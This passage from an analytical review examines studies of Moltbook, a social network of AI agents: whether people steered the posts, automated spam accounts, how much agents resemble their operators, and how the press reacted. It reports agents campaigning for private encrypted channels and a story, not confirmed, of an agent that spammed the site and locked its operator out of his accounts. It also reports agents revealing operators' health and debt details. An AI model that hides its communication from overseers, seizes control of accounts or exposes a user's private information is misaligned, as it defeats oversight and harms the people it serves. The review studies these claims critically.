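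The keywords for hostility include "humans are", which would match the harmless complaint that "the humans are screenshotting us". The match for Crustafarianism is much better. The post declares the Church of Molt open and offers the 63 remaining prophet seats, which fits Alexander's account of a founder and the first 64 agents to join. The paper calls the absurd tone and the exact numbers hallmarks of human creativity, which is only a judgement about style.

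Li also draws evidence from changes after the restart. The share of posts matching the hostility keywords fell from 0.43% before the breach to 0.14% afterwards, which Li takes as a sign that the theme had depended on operators. Use of "my human" fell almost as steeply, from 17.2% to 7.0%, but Li attributes that decline to the outage disrupting the site's own suggestions. The paper includes no test to support giving the two similar declines different causes. Posts about secret languages stayed about as common.

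The increase in advertising after the restart explains only a little of either decline. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total, which would reduce the share of all other posts by about a tenth. Two more plausible alternatives are that a few prolific accounts left or that interest faded after the first headlines, and people could have been involved in either case.

Li also uses the timing labels to estimate how quickly human influence fades within a thread. Posts by human-influenced accounts averaged 108 words, and comments two levels below averaged 19. For autonomous accounts, the figures were 113 and 22. Li fits curves to data like these and derives a "half-life" of 0.58 levels for human-seeded threads and 0.72 for the others. These figures mostly describe text length, and replies are shorter than posts no matter who started the thread. They don't show whether a person's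 ideas persisted in the replies.

### Four accounts that flooded the comments

Timing is much better at detecting mass automation than human steering. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's first ten days of data: EnronEnjoyer (46,074 comments), WinWard (40,219), MilkMan (30,970) and SlimeZone (14,136). On 5 February, the day of the flood, they averaged about 1.4 comments per second between them, too fast for people to have typed them one by one.

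The accounts mostly targeted new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. On average, they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. They may have been trying to put their comments near the top of as many threads as possible.

Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. A single controller is the most likely explanation, but separate scripts working through the same list of new posts could also comment close together. The 877 shared posts are also a small overlap for accounts that made more than 131,000 comments in total.

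Comments surged across the site at about the same time, which weakens the common date as evidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues record a peak of 2.2 million comments in a single day between 4 and 6 February, several times as many as Li collected in two weeks. The 32% is therefore a share of the comments in Li's incomplete crawl, and the four accounts' share of all comments on the site may have been much smaller.

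Their share of activity later fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. Li attributes the drop to an intervention by Moltbook, though a one-day flood would have shrunk as a share of the total anyway.

Somebody must have started these accounts, and software then sent the comments without anyone deciding on each one. A scale from "autonomous" to "human-influenced" can't represent accounts that are both steered and automated. These accounts didn't affect the 54.8% figure, because the CoV calculation ignores comments.

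### What other timing studies found

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and drew the opposite conclusion from high scores. They took the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of their crawl in March and classed 99 of them as irregular, meaning a CoV of 0.7 or more. The agents were also plainly automated, with median gaps under four minutes. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

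These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, as a program does when it handles a batch of tasks and then waits. This pattern makes the CoV very high. More than a quarter of the 545,833 gaps in the sample were shorter than one second.

This does not directly refute Li's labels, because the analysis apparently combines posts with comments and keeps the sub-second gaps that Li removed. The same agents might look more regular in their posts alone. They were also the busiest on the site, so they may not resemble ordinary accounts. But they show that uneven activity does not always indicate human involvement.

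*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their operators' posts on X and found that agents tended to resemble their own operators. Some of the resemblance could have come from people posting as their agents, so the team repeated the analysis without the accounts whose timing looked most suspicious. Their broader test flagged the 942 agents (8.8%) that met at least three of four criteria, such as little overnight posting or very long inactive periods. Testing only for a CoV above 1.0 flagged 2,142 (20.1%).

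The two tests give very different results for the same agents, and neither can be checked against known cases. The 20.1% is also misleadingly low compared with Li's 54.8%, because the median agent in this sample had only two posts. Two posts leave only one gap, so there is no variation to measure. At least half the sample therefore could not be flagged, and at least 40% of the agents that could be scored were above 1.0.

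That figure limits one criticism of Li. Data collection for this sample ended on 2 February, before the restart, so none of its agents has a gap spanning the whole outage. Uneven posting was evidently common before the outage could have caused it. Skipped visits, computers switched off at night and human orders remain possible reasons for the unevenness.

Luo and colleagues also report that posts were spread almost evenly over the day, with 26.9% between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern time, compared with the third that a perfectly even spread would give. They see this as consistent with autonomous operation, but operators posting by hand from many time zones could produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the true boundary between autonomous and human-controlled accounts cannot be observed, and they tried 18 indicators to avoid depending on any one.

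Lewis relies on narrower evidence, the gaps of less than a second that also appeared between eudaemon_0's comments. On the night of its famous post about consciousness, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Gaps this short show that software was posting, but longer gaps don't show that a person was involved, and Lewis notes that the timing of the famous post itself doesn't prove automation. Li's method discards this evidence because it excludes comments and gaps under a second.

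Lewis nonetheless accepts much of Li's conclusion, writing that news outlets were right to attribute many of the manifestos, cult leaders and spam bots to people seeking attention. She objects that the outlets ignored Li's other point, that tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another.

### What share can be stated

The timing data don't support any figure for the share of posts, or of agents, that people steered. The test flagged 54.8% of the accounts, but nobody knows how often it flags accounts that people prompt or how often it flags accounts that nobody prompts. The answer depends heavily on both rates. The test would flag 54.8% of the accounts if people were prompting 20% of them and it caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 48.5% of the rest. It would also flag 54.8% if people were prompting 60% of the accounts and it caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged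 17% of the rest.

The 15.3% is also unreliable as a minimum for autonomy, because it can include scripts that post human-written text, people with regular habits, and accounts whose few posts happened to be evenly spaced. Both percentages leave out the 82.4% of accounts with fewer than five posts, which may well have behaved differently. They also count accounts rather than posts, so an agent with five posts weighs as much as one with two thousand.

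The percentages still describe how regularly accounts posted. Among accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, about one in seven posted at fairly even intervals and a little over half posted very unevenly. To estimate human steering from these figures, researchers would have to run their own agents, prompt some and leave others alone, and check how often the labels were right. Li recommends controlled experiments of this kind.

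## How operators' settings shaped posts: matched owners and experiments

An agent that posts unattended can still reflect the person who set it up. The timing of posts can't reveal this influence, so researchers have compared agents with their operators, run agents with different settings, and tracked behaviour before and after Moltbook edited its instructions. An operator's settings can clearly change what an agent posts, but how much they did so across the site is much less certain.

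### Pairing agents with their operators

Luo and colleagues paired claimed agents with their operators through the operators' linked X accounts. On 2 February they collected the agents that had posted, and five days later up to ten of each operator's most recent tweets. They dropped tweets written only to claim an agent, which made up 15.7% of the total. This left 10,659 pairs, with 44,588 posts and 69,559 tweets.

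They scored both members of each pair on 43 features of their writing: 6 for topics, 7 for moral and political values, 12 for emotion and 18 for style. Most of the scores are counts of words or symbols. For each feature, they ranked the operators and agents separately and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 0 if the rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. After correcting for the number of tests, they found statistically significant correlations for 37 of the 43 features.

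| Feature | Correlation between operators and agents |
|---|---|
| Use of capital letters | 0.174 |
| Cryptocurrency as a topic | 0.166 |
| Negative wording | 0.153 |
| AI as a topic | 0.101 |
| Political leaning, as rated by a language model | 0.061 |
| Words about loyalty and betrayal | 0.023 |
| Words about joy | 0.001 (not significant) |

The resemblance between operators and their agents is widespread but weak. If we pick two operator-agent pairs at random, the agent of the operator who uses more capital letters will also use more of them than the other agent about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a feature with the median correlation, 0.067, the figure is about 52%.

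The correlations also show only how agents rank against each other. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, agents averaged 0.447 and operators 0.129. Agents with gloomier operators tended to be slightly less cheerful than other agents, but agents as a group were much more cheerful than operators. The language model probably sets the general tone, and the operator shifts it slightly.

Luo and colleagues argue that the correlations are respectable because one person's style on two different sites correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15. That benchmark is doubtful, since the source they cite for it is a 2011 paper on how characters in film dialogue adapt to each other's style. A better reason to expect low correlations is that ten tweets give a very rough picture of a person, so the true resemblance could be stronger than the measured one.

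The link between operator and agent could also be strong in a few pairs and absent in most. The correlation was 0.676 in the 29 pairs where both expressed a clear political position, but those are a tiny, unusual group out of 10,659 pairs.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity seems to contradict these findings, but it rests on weak evidence. They found a vocabulary overlap of 1.9% between agents' profile descriptions and those of their operators on X. By the same measure, an agent's profile overlaps with its own posts by only 2.3%, so the values are tiny even for two texts by the same agent. They also don't report the overlap for randomly matched pairs, which Luo and colleagues' method takes into account. Both studies are compatible with a faint resemblance between agents and their operators.

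### Where the resemblance could come from

Operators and agents might resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with settings. Luo and colleagues reassigned agents to operators at random 10,000 times, and the same 37 correlations were stronger than the random pairings would produce. This rules out chance and the general similarity of a site full of AI and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, but not a narrower shared cause, such as a topic that is usually written about in a certain style. To test for that, they also shuffled agents only among pairs that mentioned the same combination of topics, and 28 of the 30 features tested still showed a resemblance.

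Shared language is harder to rule out as an explanation. The word lists are in English, and for most features the researchers removed every character outside the basic Latin set. An operator who tweets in Chinese and an agent that posts in Chinese would therefore both score zero on nearly all the word counts. The steps that produced the 10,659 pairs don't include a language filter. A shared language is a real similarity, but it could show up in the results as dozens of separate ones. Rerunning the analysis on English-only pairs would show how much this matters.

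The direction of influence is also less certain than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, agents can't have influenced their operators because the tweets came first, but the methods section describes collecting the latest tweets up to 7 February, including any written after an agent was created. Someone whose agent had spent the week promoting a token may well have tweeted about it. This could inflate the resemblance in topics, though an agent is unlikely to have changed how its operator uses capital letters.

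The most serious alternative is that some operators wrote the posts themselves. Suppose they did so for a share *q* of the agents, that a person's own writing on X and Moltbook correlates at *r*, and that all the other agents bear no resemblance to their operators. The correlation across the whole sample would then be roughly

ρ ≈ q × r

If *r* were 0.5, operators would need to write for only about 13% of the agents to produce the median correlation of 0.067, and for about a third to produce the strongest correlations.

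Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the accounts that their two timing tests had flagged. Of the 37 correlations, 36 remained significant without the accounts flagged by the broader test, and 32 without those with a CoV above 1.0. The correlations themselves barely changed. This is good evidence that the flagged accounts don't explain the result. But the CoV test could not flag the many agents with only one or two posts, so many hand-written accounts could have remained. Repeating the analysis on agents with long records of machine-speed posting would be more convincing.

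If much of the resemblance came from agents writing on their own, it could have arisen in two ways. Operators may have described themselves or their interests in the persona file, or agents may have picked up habits from chats, documents and earlier tasks without anyone intending it. Luo and colleagues favour the second explanation, for two reasons.

The resemblance was just as strong among the 5,278 agents with little or no public profile description. The paper treats a missing description as a sign that the operator had not configured the agent. But an agent writes its own description when it registers, and an agent without one can still have a detailed persona file, so this test provides little evidence about persona files.

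The paper's other reason is that pairs which matched in one respect tended to match in others. Similarity in emotion and similarity in style correlated at 0.224, and the average correlation across all six combinations of topics, values, emotion and style was 0.092. The paper argues that separate settings for separate traits would not produce this. That seems right, but a single instruction to write like the operator would produce it, as would a shared language or an operator who typed the posts. The paper concedes that it can't exclude a comprehensive persona file and calls its conclusion "one of consistency, not proof".

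The study therefore establishes that agents on Moltbook carried some trace of their particular operators. It doesn't establish how the trace got there.

### What agents revealed about their operators

Luo and colleagues also searched the posts for personal information about the agents' operators. They had a Claude model flag details in each post about the person behind the agent, and ignored kinds of detail already in the agent's public profile. Counting only confident flags, 14.0% of posts and 34.6% of agents revealed such details.

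Most of what agents revealed about their operators was fairly mild. About 27% of agents mentioned their operator's work, and the paper's example is an agent that helps "my human" with Android development. About 12% gave a location, and 6% mentioned family or other relationships. Only 4.0% revealed financial details and 1.0% health details, but some of those posts were very sensitive, including accounts of debts and medical treatment.

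Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They rejected 12% of the model's confident flags and 41% of its less confident ones, and found that it had missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the posts it had not flagged. Applying these error rates to all the posts gives an estimate of about 18% with a disclosure, so 14.0% is a cautious figure. The researchers did not check whether the disclosures were true, and agents do make things up about their operators.

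It is also unclear how many of the disclosures were unwanted. Luo and colleagues point out that 47.4% of the revealing posts had a negative or mocking tone, which an operator is unlikely to have requested. But their classifier rated only 1.2% of these posts as neutral, while two other studies rated about two-thirds of Moltbook posts as neutral. The classifier may have counted complaints about broken tools as negativity towards the operator. The skill file also suggested posting about helping an operator, which effectively encouraged agents to mention the person's work.

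The paper describes three agents that revealed legal, financial or mental-health problems their operators had not tweeted about. This is not surprising, since the three operators had written only nine, two and two tweets. Still, OpenClaw's default persona file includes an instruction to keep private things private, and the operators behind such posts probably did not all want them published.

Agents that resembled their operators more were slightly more likely to reveal something. Each one-standard-deviation increase in overall resemblance was associated with a 1.32-percentage-point higher chance of disclosure. Removing the accounts that were likely run by humans made almost no difference. The resemblance may not be the cause, because an agent with access to more of its operator's files and conversations would have more to imitate and more to reveal.

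### Thirteen agents with different settings

An experiment can show what a setting does because the researchers choose the setting. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a team at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A scheduled job started each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent. All thirteen followed the same checklist for reading, commenting and posting.

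One agent was a control with default settings, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had different persona files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules. The rules gave an agent either high or low autonomy, and either allowed or prohibited memory files. The table gives the average length of a post or comment, question marks and phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, and the number of submolts in which the agent took part.

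| Agent | What differed | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona: cryptic, speaks rarely | 9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Persona: explains everything fully | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Persona: challenges consensus | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Persona: adapts to others' tone | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
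| Opus | Model: Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet | Model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT | Model: GPT 5.4 | 96 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen | Model: Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: high autonomy, memory | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: high autonomy, no memory | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: low autonomy, memory | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
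| Ghost | Rules: low autonomy, no memory | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

The persona file had the largest effect on how agents wrote. Agents with the wordiest persona wrote 28 times as many words per message as those with the tersest. Changing the model changed message length by a factor of about 2.3, and changing the rules by a factor of about 1.4.

The size of the persona effect depends heavily on the researchers' instructions. They told Oracle that "one precise sentence beats a paragraph" and that it should never ask questions, and they told Explainer to give complete answers with headers or numbered steps. So the experiment partly measured whether agents follow instructions about length, which they did. The agents on different models got no such instructions, so comparing the two effects means comparing explicit instructions with a change in default behavior. Without Oracle, the difference between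 personas shrinks to about three times, close to the difference between models.

Each condition also had only one agent, and the paper reports no tests of statistical significance. Two agents with identical settings might differ considerably after a week on a busy site, and the experiment can't show by how much, so the smaller differences are very hard to interpret. The paper suggests that Ghost explored eleven submolts because, having no memory, it formed no attachment to any of them. But the pattern reversed among the high-autonomy agents, where the one without memory visited fewer submolts than the one with it. Chance variation could easily produce such a reversal.

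The wake-up message varied too. It told the control and the persona agents to engage according to their personality file, the rules agents to follow their operating rules, and the model agents to engage with the platform. The persona agents were therefore reminded of their character every 20 minutes, which an ordinary heartbeat doesn't do. They can still be compared fairly with the control, which received the same message. Differences between the control and the eight agents in the rules and model groups could come partly from the wording. Some of the agents also talked to each other on the site, so the conditions weren't fully separate.

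Some instructions had no visible effect. Ghost and Sentinel had rules to prefer short responses and to think carefully before joining new submolts. Yet together they averaged more words than Maverick and Drifter, whose rules didn't mention length, and Ghost took part in more submolts than any other agent. Perhaps one line in a long list of rules has less influence than a character built around brevity, but four agents are too few to confirm this.

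The experiment supports the claim that a person who writes a strong character into a persona file can change an agent's style for a week without intervening again. It can't show how many of Moltbook's operators did this. Nine of the thirteen agents in the experiment used OpenClaw's default persona file, and no public count shows how many real operators left theirs unchanged.

The paper contrasts its result with a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, in which 25 agents lived in an imaginary town. According to the paper, memory and reflection explained more of those agents' social behaviour than their initial descriptions did. Both results can be true, because Park and colleagues studied how rumours spread and relationships formed, while the Columbia team mostly measured how individual agents wrote.

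### When Moltbook edited its instructions

Moltbook's own files reached far more agents than any experiment. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to these files and generally compared agents' behaviour in the week before and the week after each one. They conclude that hard constraints work, but that soft guidance works only if it becomes an explicit step in the checklist.

Their own figures don't support this very well. On 31 January, a new rule in a file that agents read limited them to 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between comments. The rule had no visible effect. Five days later, the four accounts that flooded the comments far exceeded the limit, so Moltbook's software evidently wasn't enforcing it.

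The February cap on new agents looks more successful because their first-day activity fell sharply, but the figures don't show that it changed how a typical newcomer behaved. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts afterwards, above the limit of three, so the site can't have strictly enforced it. Almost the whole drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, although the cap allowed 20. A limit of 20 could have this effect only if a few accounts had been writing nearly all the comments. A change in who was joining is at least as likely an explanation, because minting tokens had become the main activity on the site by 9 February and agents don't need to comment to mint.

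On 14 February Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the *general* submolt, and cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that these posts went from 40.5% to 35.7% of the submolt's total, which implies that other posts fell by about 79%.

| Posts per day in *general* | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 24,055 | 4,167 | −83% |
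| Everything else (calculated) | about 35,300 | about 7,500 | −79% |

The number of posts not covered by the rule fell almost as much. If both kinds would otherwise have declined at the same rate, the rule reduced cryptocurrency posts by about 18%. The share of cryptocurrency posts fell further, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, but rose to 53.1% in the week after. The rule may have reduced cryptocurrency posts for a while, but by much less than 83%.

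The evidence about explicit steps is also weak. The heartbeat file rewritten around 1 March told agents to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues count as a response to the instruction, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The researchers also seem to have split the data at 5 March, when an archive first captured the new file, so the "before" figures may include several days under the new instructions.

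The six changes in these comparisons came within about a month, so the week after one change often includes the next. The comparisons also lack a group of agents that kept the old instructions, so they can't separate the effect of an edit from everything else that happened that week. Moltbook could have created such a group by sending a new heartbeat file to a random half of its agents first.

The most believable effect of the files comes from their unedited posting examples, which use the submolt *general* by default. That submolt received 63.4% of posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that its share would be about 23% without token minting, but they seem to have subtracted the minting posts from *general* and not from the site's total. Subtracting them from both gives at least 38%. Many agents probably copied the example, although a submolt with such a broad name would attract many posts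 anyway.

### Posts that followed the site's suggestions

Li also found that posts matching the skill file's suggestions averaged 38.16 upvotes, compared with 7.74 for all other posts. The matching posts averaged more comments, 23.45 compared with 16.86, and were rated as sounding more natural.

A few posts with very high scores can dominate an average, and some early scores are unreliable because strangers could alter votes. The paper also reports a rank-based test that is less sensitive to extreme scores. We calculate from its result that a randomly chosen matching post had more upvotes than a randomly chosen other post about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. This difference is clear but much less dramatic than a fivefold one.

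The comparison doesn't show that following the suggestions earned votes. The posts that didn't match them included most of the spam, and Li's classifier labelled 52.5% of them as promotional, compared with 16.6% of the matching posts. Elsewhere the paper puts promotional posts at no more than 28% of the total in any period, so Li must have used more than one definition. Almost any group of posts with less advertising would probably have earned more votes. A fairer comparison would leave out the spam and match posts by date, submolt and author.

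The comparison also doesn't show that the skill file caused the posts. The file included a suggestion to write about life as an AI, but language models often write about that without a suggestion. The file was also there from the start, so there is no earlier period to compare.

Randomly assigning upvotes on Moltbook could also show whether agents respond to a post's score or to its content. In a 2013 experiment cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Muchnik and colleagues did this on a site used by people and found that a single random upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

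### Whether a copied trait counts as steering

10a Labs argues in *When Agents Talk* that Moltbook's agents have "delegated agency", meaning that operators decide what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, and software carries out those decisions. 10a Labs adds that agents react to the feed and to each other, so the results may be outside any one person's control.

Somebody instructed the Contrarian agent to challenge popular opinions, and it did. Nobody chose the subjects or wording of its posts, but the person who wrote the instruction steered them by deciding in advance what kind of posts they would be.

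The idea that operators steer their agents fits the matched pairs less well. If operators generally determined their agents' topics, we would expect correlations well above 0.1, even allowing for the rough measurements. Many of the traits that agents share with their operators are also ones that people rarely think about, such as how often they write "they" or use capital letters. An agent that picks these up from old conversations is influenced by its operator, but it would be odd to call that steering. The disclosures show the difference between influence and steering more clearly. A post about an operator's illness could hardly exist without that operator, who may not have wanted it published.

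Steering can sensibly be defined as making a choice about what an agent will post. This includes writing a persona, scheduling a theme and ordering a post. It excludes leaving an agent with access to one's files, although that may affect the posts just as much. Under this definition, people other than the operator did some of the steering. When an agent runs on an unedited default file, it still has instructions from OpenClaw's developers to have opinions and suggestions from Moltbook's staff about what to write.

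Researchers can't use Luo and colleagues' correlations to work out what share of posts operators steered, because the correlations combine traits that operators chose for their agents with traits the agents absorbed without being asked. To separate the two, researchers would need to get persona files and chat histories from operators and check which of the shared traits anyone had asked for.

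## How public judgement moved from alarm to dismissal

Within three days of Moltbook's opening, Elon Musk had linked it to the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control. The best-known verdict on the site, "peak AI theater", appeared a week later, on 6 February. Both judgements came before most of the evidence. The large crawls of the site were still running that day, and nobody had yet published a comparison of agents with their operators.

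Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about Moltbook or measured how opinion changed, so the record consists of what prominent people and news outlets said. The few numbers that exist don't measure public opinion. According to thezvi, an X post claiming that Anthropic "must be in full freak out mode" had 20 million views, but people also view posts they don't believe. thezvi also reports that bettors on a prediction market put the chance of a Moltbook agent suing a human by the end of February at 64%, but a person could file a lawsuit in an agent's name.

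### The first weekend

Scepticism was there from the start. In the title of a post on 30 January, Willison called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet, but in the post itself he described much of it as "the expected science fiction slop". He also found "a ton of genuinely useful information", such as an agent's guide to controlling an Android phone remotely. He had read the skill file and browsed the site, which then held 3,130 posts, but hadn't been brave enough to install OpenClaw.

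The same day, Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder, wrote on X that Moltbook was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". A takeoff is a very rapid rise in AI's abilities. Karpathy said that agents were "self-organizing" and even discussing how to speak privately, and he shared screenshots of a post asking for private spaces. The screenshots showed only what one account had posted, which is very little evidence that agents were organising. Neither 404 Media nor Wiz had yet reported the open database.

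Platformer later wrote that these screenshots were fake. Business Today (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's finding that the post "was written by a human pretending to be a bot", but the public evidence does not fully support that claim. The lines Business Today reproduces closely match eudaemon_0's campaign for encrypted messaging, and eudaemon_0 replied to Karpathy as "the agent who wrote that post about E2E encryption". In the reply, eudaemon_0 said that the encryption was meant to keep out third parties and that it had reached the top of Moltbook's leaderboard "by working with my human every step of the way". This suggests close human guidance, and a person may have written the post. But the account commented far faster than anyone can type, and Harlan Stewart, who traced similar posts, found commercial motives but did not show who wrote the text.

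### What Karpathy meant by "dumpster fire"

Late that Friday, Karpathy answered accusations of hype in a second post. He called Moltbook a dumpster fire, full of spam, scams and prompt injection, and accepted that people had prompted or faked many of the posts to earn money from attention. He had run his own agent only in an isolated computing environment, and Roytburg quotes him as saying "even then I was scared".

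In the rest of the post, which thezvi reproduces, Karpathy defended his original interest. He argued that people disagreed about Moltbook because some were looking at its current state and others at the direction of change. He thought it was unprecedented for about 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, to share a place where all of them could read and write. He expected hard-to-predict consequences, such as text that spreads between agents like a virus, and delusions in both agents and people. He wasn't sure he was seeing a coordinated "skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. In his summary, he said he might be "overhyping" what people could see that day, but was "not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle".

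Karpathy conceded that the site was in a terrible state but did not change his mind about where such networks might lead. Press accounts mostly reported the concession. TechRadar wrote that he "reversed course", Futurism listed him among the "hype men" who had begun to "walk back their remarks", and an Associated Press report carried by Fortune said he had "backtracked".

A weak point in his defence was that the network was probably much smaller than he thought. His figure of 150,000 matches Moltbook's count of registered accounts, but the nearly complete crawl that ended the next morning found only 5,981 agents in the comment network. Some others may have been reading without commenting.

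### Musk, MOLT and an unplugged computer

Musk's best-known remark came after the "dumpster fire" post, although TechRadar's summary implies the opposite order. According to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another* (Ma, 2026), Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, posted "We're in the singularity" on Friday, and Musk replied "Yeah". On Saturday, Musk replied to a post by Karpathy, "Just the very early stages of the singularity", and added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

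By then Musk could have read Karpathy's list of problems and perhaps 404 Media's report on the database. His two sentences contain neither evidence about Moltbook nor a warning, although Ma's headline calls them a warning. According to The Week's summary, Alex Kantrowitz also called them a warning in the *Boston Globe* and told readers to heed it. The Week cites more than 1.6 million agents, a total Moltbook reached around 5 February, so some commentators were still alarmed after the first fakes were exposed.

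Speculators had also noticed the site. A cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside Moltbook, and Axios reported on 31 January that it had risen by more than 1,800% in 24 hours. The rise accelerated after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account. Neither the follow nor the price is good evidence of what anyone believed about agents, since a follow isn't an endorsement and the price of a new token can jump on very little trading. But the rise gave people with tokens to sell a reason to keep the excitement going. Another token, named after the agent Shellraiser, had a stated market value of $4.35 million, though Alexander assumed that the figure was fake.

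Some of the alarm came from stories that outsiders couldn't check. In one, an operator told an agent called sam_altman to save the environment. The agent flooded Moltbook with long comments urging other agents to save water by writing less, then supposedly locked its operator out of his accounts until a friend unplugged the computer it ran on. Kat Woods retold the story and took it as a reason to pause AI development. She had seen the spam herself, but her evidence for the lockout was the operator's posts on X and a screenshot of a Moltbook post that she couldn't find on the site. thezvi guessed that the operator had staged it as a joke and then lost control of the agent.

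Other commentators already doubted the screenshots. Mike Peterson of The Mac Observer wrote on 31 January that Moltbook was a real feed of agents' posts but that viral screenshots were "a weak form of evidence". His headline called the conspiracy posts "mostly fake".

On 1 February, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more careful case for taking the site seriously. In *Into the mist*, Clark (2026) compared Moltbook to a "wright brothers demo", an early, crude demonstration of something that would become important. He mentioned the cryptocurrency scams and the security problems. But he described the conversation as "driven by AI agents, rather than people", though nobody had measured whether this was true. Clark also had a stake in the subject, since his company makes Claude, the model behind many of the agents.

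### From security warnings to "AI theater"

The AI critic Gary Marcus published his warning before Wiz released its report on 2 February. He called OpenClaw "a disaster waiting to happen" and "basically a weaponized aerosol", and coined the term "chatbot transmitted disease" for an infection that could expose any password a user types. His warning didn't depend on evidence about Moltbook's posts, because researchers had documented prompt injection long before. Roytburg's article ran under a headline about AI leaders "begging people not to use Moltbook", but the warnings she quotes from Marcus and Karpathy are mainly about running OpenClaw.

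Also on 2 February, the *New York Times* quoted Willison calling the content "complete slop". In the same article, he described Moltbook as evidence that agents had "become significantly more powerful over the past few months". The two remarks are compatible, because an agent that writes badly can still need considerable skill to register an account, use an API and keep returning to a site. TechRadar later quoted only the "complete slop" remark.

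Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a Cisco conference on 3 February that Moltbook was "maybe" a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. Wiz's report was already available, but Altman's remark was a forecast about popularity and didn't address who had written the posts. The forecast has held up fairly well for Moltbook, where far fewer agents were posting by April. Altman may have had a stake in the comparison, because OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator later in February.

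On 6 February, MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's "Moltbook was peak AI theater". In the opening, reproduced in Art of the Prank's *Am I hallucinating?*, Heaven writes that the site reveals more about "our own current mania for AI" than about the future of agents. He could draw on Wiz's report, Stewart's tracing and several demonstrations that people could post as agents.

Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) excerpts the central passage, in which Heaven says that people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments. He adds that the posts bots did write were still "more puppetry than autonomy", because people create the accounts and supply the prompts. He quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agent systems for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

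The distinction soon disappeared. On 8 February, Business Today ran a headline saying that Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself, although Heaven had discussed "bot-written posts". On 12 February, *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* (Muldowney, Hanna and Bender, 2026) went further by putting "AI" itself in quotation marks.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, dismissed Moltbook for a different reason. In an Instagram question-and-answer session in February, he said he didn't find it "particularly interesting". According to Telecom Live's *Meta’s CTO*, he explained that the bots had learned from human writing, so nobody should be surprised when, "left to their own devices", they "talk like us". He did enjoy the idea of people sneaking onto the site and posing as bots.

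### Reactions to Meta's purchase

When Meta confirmed on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, TechCrunch's headline called the site the network that "went viral because of fake posts". A Meta spokesperson talked instead about "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses".

TechRadar judged the deal a "straightforward acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to gain a company's staff, and thought Meta wanted the team's work on identifying agents. This fits the internal post in which Vishal Shah, another Meta executive, praised Moltbook's registry of agents. It is also consistent with Bosworth's lack of interest a month earlier, since Meta could want the team without caring what the agents had written. TechRadar's overall verdict was milder than those of early February: it considered Moltbook "a real platform generating real data" that had attracted a lot of exaggerated coverage.

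The purchase is weak evidence that the agents wrote their own posts, because a company could want a directory of agents even if people told them what to write.

### Four readings of the site

By March, commentators had interpreted Moltbook in four main ways: as an early look at agents acting together, as a performance by people, as an echo of the models' training data, and as a security hazard.

Clark's case for an early look rests on Moltbook's size and variety, and doesn't depend on any of the viral posts. Earlier experiments had usually involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had thousands within days, set up by strangers with different purposes, tools and files. Tom Bielecki, quoted by thezvi, compared it to a robot-fighting contest in which people tinker with their machines before sending them into the arena. Such a varied group might behave in ways that a controlled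 experiment would miss. thezvi adds that it was useful to find this out in public, mostly in English, and while the agents could do only limited damage. Clark's own questions were about the future, such as whether agents would use a site like this to influence newcomers, or what would happen if a company trained models on its best discussions.

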